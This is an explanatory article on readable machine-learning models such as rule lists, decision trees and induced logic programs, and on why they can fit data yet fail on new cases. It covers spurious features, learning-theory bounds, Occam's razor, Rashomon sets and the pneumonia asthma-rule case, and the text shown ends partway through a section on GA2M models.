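# Readable but wrong rules learned by AI, and why people believe them

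## Rule lists, decision trees and induced logic programs

Machine learning builds predictive models from examples, and some of its methods produce readable models, whose full decision procedure a person can follow and apply by hand. A readable model may fit its examples well and still be wrong about new cases. People may also find it more convincing than they should because they can read it.

Three forms of readable model come up again and again in the research: the rule list, the decision tree and the induced logic program.

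### Rule lists

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that matches a case decides it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a short one learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts recidivism, here meaning a new arrest within two years, from age, sex and the number of prior offences ("priors"):

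```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male, predict yes
else if age is 21–23 and priors are 2–3, predict yes
else if priors are more than 3, predict yes
else predict no
```

The order of the lines matters. A man of 19 with five priors gets "yes" from the first line, so the third is never applied. A woman of 22 with one prior matches none of the first three lines and gets the default, "no".

Many learners build such lists greedily, adding whichever rule looks best at the moment. The algorithm of Angelino and colleagues, CORELS, instead searches all the lists that it could assemble from a stock of ready-made conditions, and looks for the list *d* with the smallest value of

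R(d) = ℓ(d) + λK

Here ℓ(d) is the fraction of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the default, and λ is a small penalty per rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule adds the same penalty as misclassifying 1% of the training cases. With 1,000 training cases, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than ten errors.

The number of possible lists grows exponentially, so trying them all is impractical. CORELS instead uses branch and bound, starting from an empty list and extending it one condition at a time. For each partial list, it adds the errors its rules have already made to a penalty for its length. No extension can undo those errors, because the first matching rule decides each case. If the sum is no better than the score of the best complete list found so far, the algorithm discards the partial list and every list that begins with it. When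 nothing is left to examine, the best list found is provably optimal. On the data sets in the CORELS paper, the algorithm usually found the best list in seconds and took about ten minutes to complete the proof.

The proof covers only the training cases and the available conditions. Angelino and colleagues call their models "predictive only", meaning that the models do not describe causes, and warn against using them to make policy.

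### Decision trees

A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a case that ends in a prediction. A toy data set from Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, is small enough to work through by hand:

| Person | Likes playing with Lego? | Occupation | Happy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | Lego builder | yes |
| Claire | yes | estate agent | no |
| Bob | no | Lego builder | no |
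| Dave | no | estate agent | no |

This tree fits all four people:

```
Does the person enjoy Lego?
   no  → not happy
   yes → Is the person a Lego builder?
            yes → happy
            no  → not happy
```

Learners usually grow a decision tree by greedy splitting. The learner scores every available question by how well it separates the outcomes of all the training cases, then splits the cases on the best one. It repeats this within each part until all the cases there share an outcome or the tree reaches a size limit. Each end point, or leaf, predicts the majority outcome of the training cases that reach it.

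A common score is entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of positive cases. It is 0 when all cases are in the same class and 1 when they are split evenly. In the table, one person in four is happy, so the entropy is about 0.81. The question about Lego puts Alice and Claire in one group (entropy 1) and Bob and Dave in the other (entropy 0), for an average of 0.5. The question about jobs gives the same average, so the learner may start with either and then needs one more question to complete the tree.

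Greedy splitting chooses each question in a decision tree for its immediate benefit and ignores which later splits it makes possible. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes it as still the most popular approach, "fast but provably suboptimal". Earlier comparisons cited in the paper found that it loses one to two percentage points of accuracy on average, and as many as ten on some data sets. The paper's method searches thoroughly near the root, where a poor question does the most damage, and greedily near the leaves.

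In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on 109 real data sets and found that optimal trees were on average both smaller and more accurate. Under a fixed depth limit, greedy trees did not catch up as the number of training cases grew. A greedy tree may therefore fit the data fairly well, but a smaller and more accurate tree may exist for the same data.

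### Logic programs

An induced logic program is a set of logical clauses that a learner has constructed from examples and background knowledge. For the four people above, the background knowledge consists of facts about who has which job and who enjoys Lego. The happy person, Alice, is the positive example, and the other three are negative examples. The learned program is a single clause:

```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
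```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and", so the clause means that anyone who is a Lego builder and enjoys Lego is happy.

The learner has to find a hypothesis which, together with the background knowledge, entails (has as a logical consequence) every positive example and no negative one. Cropper and Dumančić test six candidate clauses against this table. "Lego builders are happy" fails because it entails that Bob is happy, and he is a negative example. "Estate agents are happy" fails because it does not entail that Alice is happy. Only the clause with both Lego conditions passes, but the table contains just one happy person, so a perfect fit does not show that the rule is right.

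Real examples contain errors, so most systems settle for a hypothesis that entails as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. They usually prefer shorter hypotheses too. The learner in *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) first minimises the number of misclassified examples and only then the length of the program. It will add any number of conditions to correct one training error, whereas CORELS will leave several errors uncorrected to save a rule. Two learners can therefore produce different readable rules from the same records only because their designers weighed length against errors differently.

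Logic programs can also describe relations between things, which a table of features handles badly. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, report a program for noughts and crosses. Under part of this program, X has a winning position if X can make a move that leaves X with exactly two pairs and O with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. Anyone who knows the game can confirm this rule by working through O's possible replies. Reasoning alone can't confirm the recidivism list, because its truth depends on how people in a particular place and period behave.

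### Training, held-out and off-distribution data

Training data are the cases from which the learner builds the model. Held-out data are cases from the same source that the developers set aside to measure accuracy. Angelino and colleagues used a common variant, ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the records into ten parts, learned from nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. This procedure detects a model that has only memorised its training cases, but it does not measure how accurate a list learned in Broward County would be in Chicago.

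That takes off-distribution data, which come from a different population, place, time or practice. In the notation of the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), test data are off-distribution when the joint distribution of the features X and the outcome Y differs from that of the training data. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes, as when a county has older defendants but people of a given age and record behave as before. In other cases the relation between features and outcome changes, for instance because the police start making arrests for offences they used to ignore. A rule's conditions then still pick out the same people, but its predictions are wrong.

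*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses 14 data sets. One is split at the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, after which euro-zone interest rates and consumer confidence changed abruptly. Another separates states with different industries and levels of education, and a third holds out a hospital whose scanners and tissue stains give images a different colour and texture.

A toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows why held-out data cannot replace such a test. The task is to tell pictures of stars from those of moons. Shape separates them, but so does the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller, and so does position, because each kind tends to appear in its own place. All three rules succeed on both the training data and the held-out data. The pixel-counting rule fails on pictures with randomised sizes. A standard neural network trained on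 the original pictures learned the position rule.

Little is known about whether readable models hold up better or worse than opaque ones when the data shift away from what they were trained on. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of another kind of readable model, calls the question largely unanswered and notes that most research on such shifts has dealt with images and text. Rule lists and trees, by contrast, are mostly used on tables.

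### Readable models and post hoc explanations

A post hoc explanation is a readable account of an opaque model, made after the model is built. It often takes the form of a rule or a small tree, so it can look exactly like a readable model, but the opaque model still makes the predictions.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agreed with the opaque model in every case, nobody would need the opaque model. An explanation that agrees in 90% of cases misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are. Even close agreement proves little about how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary recidivism score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to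 the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation can use race even if COMPAS does not.

A readable model avoids this problem because the reader sees what produces the prediction. The three-rule list above is also about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data, which is a strong argument for using it instead. But Rudin notes that "explanation" in this debate means an account of how a model works, not of how the world works. A reader can see from the list exactly what it will predict for a man of 19, but cannot tell from it whether that prediction will hold for men of 19 in another county.

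### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Advocates of readable models expect them to help people judge when to believe a prediction. Babbar and colleagues write that simple trees help users choose whether to trust a model. Testing that expectation requires distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice, and overreliance is following that advice when it is wrong. These definitions follow *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on the subject, 20 of which used novices.

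People's trust in a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about who would follow a wrong rule. A rule's comprehensibility is how accurately a person can apply it to new cases, and its plausibility is how likely a person is to accept it as right. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, complain that many researchers assume that rules are interpretable because of their form.

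### Overlapping and redundant rules

The form itself can mislead. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, examined the output of widely used rule learners, including rule sets, which unlike rule lists have no order. In a rule set, two rules that predict different outcomes may both match the same case. One of their examples contains these two rules, here slightly shortened:

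```
if salary > 0 and colour is blue and weight > 80, predict 1
if size > 120 and weight < 85, predict 0
```

A case with a salary, the colour blue, a size of 130 and a weight of 82 satisfies both rules. A tie-breaking procedure outside the rules then makes the prediction, so a reader who stops at the first matching rule may get the wrong answer. About half of all pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped in rule sets from the Orange toolkit, and 99% did in those from a system called Boomer. Boomer deliberately combines many weak rules to gain accuracy, so the overlaps are not an engineering defect, but they make its output poorly suited to being read one rule at a time.

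Trees have no overlaps, because each case follows a single path, but they do have redundant conditions. The small tree about Lego contains one. Claire's path reads "enjoys Lego, is not a Lego builder, therefore not happy", but the tree would classify her as unhappy even if she didn't enjoy Lego. Siala and colleagues found redundant conditions in at least 175 of 196 classification trees from the popular scikit-learn library, where they made up about a third of all conditions in the affected trees. Optimal trees had fewer. Redundant conditions don't change the predictions, but they mislead readers about what the predictions depended on.

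Siala and colleagues left rule lists out of their experiments because reasons are harder still to extract from them. Finding a minimal set of facts that guarantees a list's prediction is NP-hard in general, so people can't do it by hand for long lists. Even the three-rule list for recidivism takes some thought. The woman of 22 with one prior gets "no". Being 22 with one prior is sufficient for that prediction, and so is being female with one prior, but neither reason appears in the list.

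## How a readable rule can fit its data and still be wrong

People use rules to predict new cases, decide what to do, or capture a concept that somebody had in mind. A rule can fit its training data well and still fail at any of these.

### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a chance fit, where a learner tries so many rules that some match the training outcomes by luck. Suppose it has the records of 20 patients and a million candidate rules, none of which has any connection with the illness, so each has a 50% chance of being right about any patient. The probability that a particular rule gets all 20 patients right is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so the learner should expect to find about one rule that does. That rule may be as short and clear as a genuine one, but its accuracy will fall to about 50% on patients who were not in the training data.

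A rule can also depend on a spurious feature, one whose link to the outcome in the training data may not hold elsewhere. Such a rule does well on held-out cases, as the pixel-counting rule for stars and moons did, but fails when the link breaks, for example at a hospital that keeps its records differently.

Some rules predict correctly but mislead people who use them to choose an action. Imagine a school that tutors its weakest pupils. Among the tutored pupils, 40% fail the final exam, compared with 20% of the others. A rule that predicts more failures among tutored pupils is true, and will still be true next year and at other schools that select pupils the same way. But a head teacher who cancels the tutoring because of this rule may raise those pupils' failure rate to 60%. No test of predictive accuracy would reveal this problem, because the predictions are accurate as long as the school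 keeps its policy. A rule that links asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia is dangerous for the same reason.

Finally, a rule may fit every example and still miss the concept the teacher meant. Such a correct-unintended rule need not be false about anything, but it is wrong because the teacher wanted a different rule and the examples included no case where the two disagree. This happens easily when there are few examples, as in the visual puzzles of the ConceptARC test, but it can also happen with many examples if they all leave out the cases where the rules disagree.

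*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set with this gap. It contained a million strings of parentheses. Half were properly nested, like "(())()", and the rest had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The rules "accept if the numbers are equal" and "accept if the parentheses are properly nested" both fit these data perfectly. The researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and all of them reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. They then tested the networks on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but bad nesting. Some networks followed the counting rule and accepted nearly all of these strings, others followed the nesting rule, and a small group used only the first symbol. Which rule a network followed depended on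 the number of layers, the training settings and the random seed. These networks are opaque, but the ambiguity was in the data, so it would also have affected a system that learns readable rules.

### A marker that stops working

A spurious feature can beat a genuine cause in a fair contest, as an invented example shows. Half the patients on a ward have an infection that comes from contaminated water. Whether a patient drank the water matches whether the patient is infected in 90% of cases, on this ward and everywhere else. Nurses also put a yellow wristband on anyone they suspect of being infected, and they are good at it: in the training data the wristband matches the infection in 95% of cases. The learner has two candidate rules:

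```
if the patient drank the water, predict infected, else predict not infected
if the patient has a yellow wristband, predict infected, else predict not infected
```

On 10,000 training cases, the water rule makes 1,000 errors and the wristband rule makes 500. The rules are equally short, so a learner that penalises length, such as CORELS, still selects the wristband rule. That rule is also 95% accurate on held-out cases from the same ward. Some months later, the hospital starts giving yellow wristbands to every second patient to show who eats at the first lunch sitting.

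| Rule | Training cases | Held-out cases | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drank the water | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Yellow wristband | 95% | 95% | 50% |

Nobody made a technical mistake here, and letting the learner combine both features would not have helped. If their errors are independent, the two features give different answers for 14% of patients, and the wristband is right in about two-thirds of those cases. The best combined rule therefore follows the wristband and ignores the water. More training data would only have made the wrong choice more certain. Someone who knew why nurses hand out wristbands could have foreseen the problem, but that knowledge is not in the records.

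Evidence from real data does not support using only causes as features as a general policy, though the example seems to recommend it. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, discuss a benchmark by Nastl and Hardt that covers 16 data sets in table form. Models that used every available feature did better than models restricted to causal ones, both on data from the original source and on data from elsewhere. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that influence both the features and the outcome. A feature that causes nothing may still carry information about a hidden confounder, which a model loses by dropping that feature.

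The wristband would still be worth keeping if the change of practice had lowered its match with infection only to 92%, since the water rule never does better than 90%. The choice depends on how far the link weakens, which cannot be learned from the training data. Hidden confounders can even make a link appear reversed. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rose with a feature within every environment, but a linear model fitted to the pooled data gave that feature a negative coefficient, which is easy to read but has the wrong sign.

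### What a short rule guarantees

Statistical learning theory can say how far a rule's training error may understate its true error, meaning its error rate on new cases from the same source. Let *n* be the number of training cases, which must be independent draws from that source, and let *H* be the set of candidate rules, fixed before anyone looks at the data. For any single rule, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that this happens to at least one of the |H| candidates is at most |H| times as large. Setting that product equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

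true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all candidates at once, including the one the learner picks. With a million candidate rules, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.03, so a rule with 5% training error has a true error of at most about 8%. With only 100 cases, the term is 0.29, which is too large to be of much use.

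Limiting the length of rules limits |H|, the number of candidate rules. A learner restricted to rules written in 20 binary digits has about a million candidates, and each further digit doubles the number. When there are few candidates, a good fit is unlikely to be luck, so the bound does protect against chance fits.

The gain from shortness is modest, though. Cutting the candidates from a million to a thousand lowers the added term from 0.029 to 0.022. Testing the rule on 10,000 held-out cases gives a smaller term, 0.012, however long the rule is. This is because the rule is already fixed when the test begins, so there is just one candidate and ln|H| is zero.

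All of this assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If they don't, a further quantity comes in, the total variation distance between the two joint distributions of features and outcomes. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. "The rule gives the wrong answer" is such an event, so its probability can differ between the two sources by up to that distance. Adding the pieces together, with a million candidates and 10,000 cases:

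error in use ≤ training error + 0.03 + total variation distance

On the ward, the distance between the old and new distributions of wristbands and infections is 0.45. The error of the wristband rule rises by the same amount, from 0.05 to 0.50, which is the most the bound allows. Making a rule shorter or collecting more cases on the same ward reduces only the middle term. Nobody can calculate the last term from the training data, because it depends on where people will use the rule. For example, testing a short decision tree for predicting COVID-19 deaths on held-out patients from one hospital could not show how well it would do in others.

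### Is a simpler rule more likely to be true?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. In machine learning, it can mean that simple models are easier to understand, which hardly anyone disputes. It can also mean that they are more likely to be accurate, which researchers have debated for decades.

Blumer and colleagues gave the classic defence of simple hypotheses in *Occam's razor* (1987). They proved that an efficient method for finding a nearly minimal hypothesis that fits the observations is also a method for learning to predict. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* explains the result in terms of compression. An "Occam algorithm" takes *m* labelled cases and returns a hypothesis that labels them all correctly and whose length grows more slowly than *m*. For large *m*, the hypothesis compresses the labels, because anyone who has it can reconstruct them from the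 unlabelled cases. A table that stores every case and its label also fits perfectly, but it grows in step with the data and has no predictive power.

The proof counts candidates, as above, but for rules that make no training errors. A rule with a true error above ε gets all *m* independent cases right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. With |H| candidates, the probability that at least one such rule gets every case right is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. For a million candidates, 500 cases and ε = 0.05, that is less than one in 100,000.

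The proof requires a small set of candidate rules, but the rules don't have to be simple. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), illustrates this with a deliberately absurd learner. All possible rules are numbered in some order, and the learner considers only those whose number has the form m^(m^m), where *m* is a prime no larger than the number of cases. Nearly all of these rules are enormously long, but there are so few of them that one that fits all the data comes with the same kind of guarantee as a short rule. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, traces this objection back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl in 1978 and finds it again in Pedro Domingos's 1999 critique of the razor.

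The philosopher Daniel Herrmann turned this into an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which searches only the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that his algorithm is not well defined, because a hypothesis can have infinitely many representations, none of which is the most complex. They also give a practical reason to start with short hypotheses. Without information about its target, a learner can start at length zero and raise the limit until the search includes the target, whereas an arbitrary small set might never include it. But they agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) similarly concludes that Blumer and colleagues' theorem is sound but does not show that we should prefer the simpler of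 two hypotheses that fit equally well.

Practical evidence also counts against Occam's razor. In *Occam's razor in machine learning*, Webb describes "grafting", a procedure that systematically adds complexity to finished decision trees while reducing their prediction error. A reader therefore cannot assume that the smaller of two trees is more accurate, although the comparison of optimal and greedy trees showed that complex trees are not better in general.

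A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as simple. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised it with an invented word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that emeralds first examined after *t* will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue.

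Goodman argued that "grue" looks more complicated than "green" only to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Its definition mentions a time, but so would the definition of "green" for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", Goodman's word for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. That person would define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen". Nothing in the form of the two languages favours either one. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions. This explains their choice of word but does not guarantee that predictions using "green" will continue to be correct.

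Rule learners face this problem too. In the recidivism list from CORELS, "priors are 2–3" counts as one condition only because someone included it in the set of available conditions. If the set had included "risk group 7", defined elsewhere by a page of formulas, then "if risk group 7, predict yes" would have counted as equally short. So the designer's choice of conditions determines which rules count as simple. A short rule can also be too flexible. The rule "predict yes if sin(αx) is positive" has only one adjustable number, α, but Sterkenburg points out that rules of this form can reproduce any pattern of labels on sets of points of any size. A good fit from such a rule is therefore no evidence that it will predict new cases correctly.

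His own defence of the razor takes these objections into account. He applies simplicity to whole classes of rules and measures it by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of cases for which the class can produce every possible labelling. Unlike a rule's length, this number does not depend on how each rule is worded. The sine rules have an infinite VC dimension and so count as maximally complex. In a sequel of the same title, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to learners that trade some fit for simplicity. He argues that anyone who wants training error to be a reliable guide to true error must make some such trade, and his argument does not assume that the truth is simple. He notes that a change in the distribution undermines the guarantee.

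This is a good defence of a learner that penalises complexity, but it is much less useful to the reader of a finished rule. The guarantee depends on how many rules the learner could have returned, which a reader cannot tell from the rule itself. The same three-line rule deserves more confidence if a doctor proposed it before seeing the data than if a program picked it from a million candidates. If the developers also changed the conditions a rule could use after looking at early results, the real number of candidates is larger still, and perhaps nobody knows what it is.

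### Other rules that fit equally well

Learners usually return one model, although many others may predict about as well. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this in 2001 and named it after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. The Rashomon set is the set of different models that predict about equally well on the same data. Formally, if R is the score that the learner minimises and *d*\* the model with the best score, the set contains every model *d* for which

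R(d) ≤ R(d\*) + θ

where θ is a tolerance chosen by the analyst.

Until recently such sets were mostly a theoretical idea, because listing them took too much computing. *Falling Trees* (2026) describes methods for finding them for decision trees, rule sets and rule lists. The rule-list method builds on the work of Angelino and colleagues. Even for small trees, the calculation needed immense amounts of memory and time. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), Heile, McTavish and colleagues present an approximate method that reduces both by orders of magnitude and regularly recovers almost the whole set. They see the set as a way for users to apply knowledge that is hard to write into a learner's objective. For instance, a doctor could reject every tree that uses wristbands and keep the best remaining one.

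A reader who sees only one rule can easily draw conclusions that the data do not support. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the models in a Rashomon set may be equally accurate yet rely on different features. If a rule uses age but not income, income may still predict the outcome just as well, and a rule that uses income may have been passed over because it got one more case wrong. Predictions for individual people are uncertain for the same reason. Two rules that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of cases, so a person whom the published rule labels high-risk might be low-risk under an equally good unpublished rule.

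Even when a method such as CORELS can prove that a rule is optimal on the training data, the rule's lead may be far too small to show that it is really more accurate than the others. In the example with a million candidates and 10,000 cases, the bound allows each rule's true error to be up to about three percentage points above or below its training error. The rule with the lowest true error could therefore have a training error nearly six percentage points higher than the winner's. Real differences are often smaller than this worst case, but a lead of a tenth of a percentage point on the training data is still poor evidence that one rule is better than another.

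Large Rashomon sets have advantages. *Falling Trees* cites proofs that, for noisy data in tables, some simple models perform about as well as complex ones. This helps anyone who wants a readable model, although noise may also leave a great many to choose from. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* adds that a varied set is more likely to contain a model that lacks whatever weakness appears in use. But it also notes that each additional model an organisation releases can leak more information about the people in the training data.

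Showing readers several rival rules may help, but only if a sound rule is among them. On the ward, the water rule is five percentage points less accurate than the wristband rule on the training data. An analyst who keeps only rules within one point of the most accurate will never see the water rule, and the rules that remain may all depend on wristbands. In the parentheses data of Li and colleagues, by contrast, counting and nesting both fit perfectly, so even a tolerance of zero would keep both.

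### Wrong about the world or wrong about a model

In the examples so far, the rule itself made the predictions, and its errors were about the world. A post hoc explanation can also misdescribe the opaque model it summarises. The two kinds of error are independent, since a summary can accurately describe a model that is wrong about the world, or state something true about the world that the model does not use. Rudin argues that such summaries must be wrong somewhere, but the argument does not show where, which matters a great deal if the errors fall mainly on unfamiliar cases.

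In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this on two-layer transformers, which are small enough to study closely. They trained the transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and measured how well they predicted closing brackets far from the matching opening brackets. The transformers predicted these perfectly on held-out strings with familiar structures, almost perfectly on new structures, and with about 75% accuracy on nesting deeper than any in training.

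Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier symbols a network uses. Interpretability researchers often do this to make a network easier to visualise and describe. One method kept only a few dimensions of the vectors that control attention, and another replaced each vector with the nearest of a small number of typical ones. The team compared the simplified networks' predictions with those of the originals.

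With only four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. Their predictions differed considerably on new structures, which the original handled almost perfectly. The simplification kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer detail that the original needed for harder strings. Anyone who studied only the simplified version would have concluded that the network generalised worse than it did.

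Another simplification, which made the network attend only to the symbol with the highest score, was wrong in the opposite direction. It matched the original network everywhere except on very deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. It was therefore a wrong account of the network, even though it was a better account of how brackets work. A safety reviewer who relied on it would have expected the network to succeed on strings where it failed.

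The effect also appeared in four-layer networks that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on the new languages. Agreement fell most on tasks that require precise copying. When the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code, simplifying one component cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. But agreement did not clearly fall on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, so testing on unfamiliar data does not always reveal that a simplified version is wrong. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger discrepancies.

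*Position* (2026), a later paper on how researchers should study AI systems, supports the warning. It argues that checking an explanation only on the distribution that produced it can create an illusion of understanding, and it proposes unfamiliar data as a natural stress test. Another later study, by Li and colleagues, was more hopeful. They found that observing the inside of their parentheses networks on familiar data alone could often reveal what the networks would do on unfamiliar data. Some networks had attention components that tracked whether a string broke the nesting rule, and these networks usually followed that rule on new strings.

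The same experiments show that a forecast can be accurate even when the explanation behind it is wrong. When Li and colleagues disabled those components, they found that some had been suppressing the nesting rule instead of carrying it out. The components were still a useful sign of which rule a network had learned, but they may stop being one if people train networks differently.

The networks that judged strings by their first symbol did so only on unfamiliar strings. They can't have used that shortcut on familiar ones, where they were at least 99% accurate, because it accepts half of the bad strings. A summary could therefore have described their behaviour on familiar strings perfectly and still have missed the rule they used on unfamiliar ones. This risk is peculiar to opaque models. A rule list or decision tree can't switch rules in this way, because its full procedure is written out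 and applies to every case.

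## Two medical rules, one for pneumonia and one for COVID-19

In the mid-1990s, a program learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rule looked wrong, so the researchers took it to doctors before anyone could act on it. In 2020, another team published a small decision tree for predicting which COVID-19 patients would die. Doctors had little reason to suspect the tree because it agreed with medical knowledge, but it did worse on patients from other hospitals.

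### The pneumonia project

Many people with pneumonia can recover safely at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable than a hospital stay. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of identifying these patients. It used the records of 14,199 adults whom 78 American hospitals had treated for pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. Each record held 46 findings from admission, such as age, temperature, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers built their models from 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

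One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains how it worked. One program generated many rules, such as "if age is below 23 and the blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, predict low risk". A second program then selected some of them, treating it as a worse error to send home a patient who would die than to hospitalize one who would have survived anyway.

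When a missed death and a false alarm counted equally, the rules were right about 90% of the test patients, but only because they labeled nearly everyone low-risk, and almost 10% of that group died. When a missed death counted 30 times as much as a false alarm, the rules labeled 1,521 patients low-risk, of whom 15 died. That met the doctors' target death rate of about 1%, but the rules were now right about only 45% of all patients.

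These models were only partly readable. According to Cooper and colleagues, the stock contained 738 rules, and the finished models used between 90 and 427 of them. When rules gave different predictions for a patient, the model took a weighted vote. Each rule was easy to understand by itself, but hardly anyone would work through 200 of them to find out what they predicted together.

### The asthma rule

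One rule linked a history of asthma with a lower risk of death. Neither of the project's two papers described above mentions it. Rich Caruana, a member of the project, described it two decades later with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The paper reports that the pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

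Caruana (2017) explains the pattern more cautiously in a later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. He recalls that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the first project meeting after the program learned it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably true. They said this might be because people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing, seek help sooner, and probably receive more aggressive treatment.

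This explanation is plausible, but neither account includes a test of it, and the 46 findings could not be used to test it because they describe patients at admission, not their later treatment. Every patient in the data was admitted to hospital, so admission alone cannot explain why some died less often than others. Intensive care could explain it, and so could a lower threshold for admission. If doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, the asthma patients in the data would have been less ill on average. In either case, the low death rate in hospital is not evidence that these patients would be safe at home.

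The project depended on that inference. Cooper and colleagues say they assumed that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. Asthma patients are a likely exception. Testing the rule on the 4,352 held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because they had all received hospital care too. A trial that sent patients home at random could have, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it would be unethical. They proposed instead to give a model's advice to some doctors and not to others, then compare how their patients fared.

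Like the rule about tutored pupils, the asthma rule predicts well but is a bad guide to action. Caruana points out that whether this matters depends on who uses the rule. An insurance company will forecast deaths more accurately if its model includes the asthma pattern, because asthma patients will continue to receive the same care. But a hospital that uses the model to send them home takes that care away.

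The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they did not know what else might need correcting. Pregnant women might also have received especially aggressive treatment and so have looked safe to send home. The team decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too but could be corrected by changing a single weight.

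### Editing the pattern out

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 records with a more flexible kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions (GA2M). It calculates the probability of death, *p*, from

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

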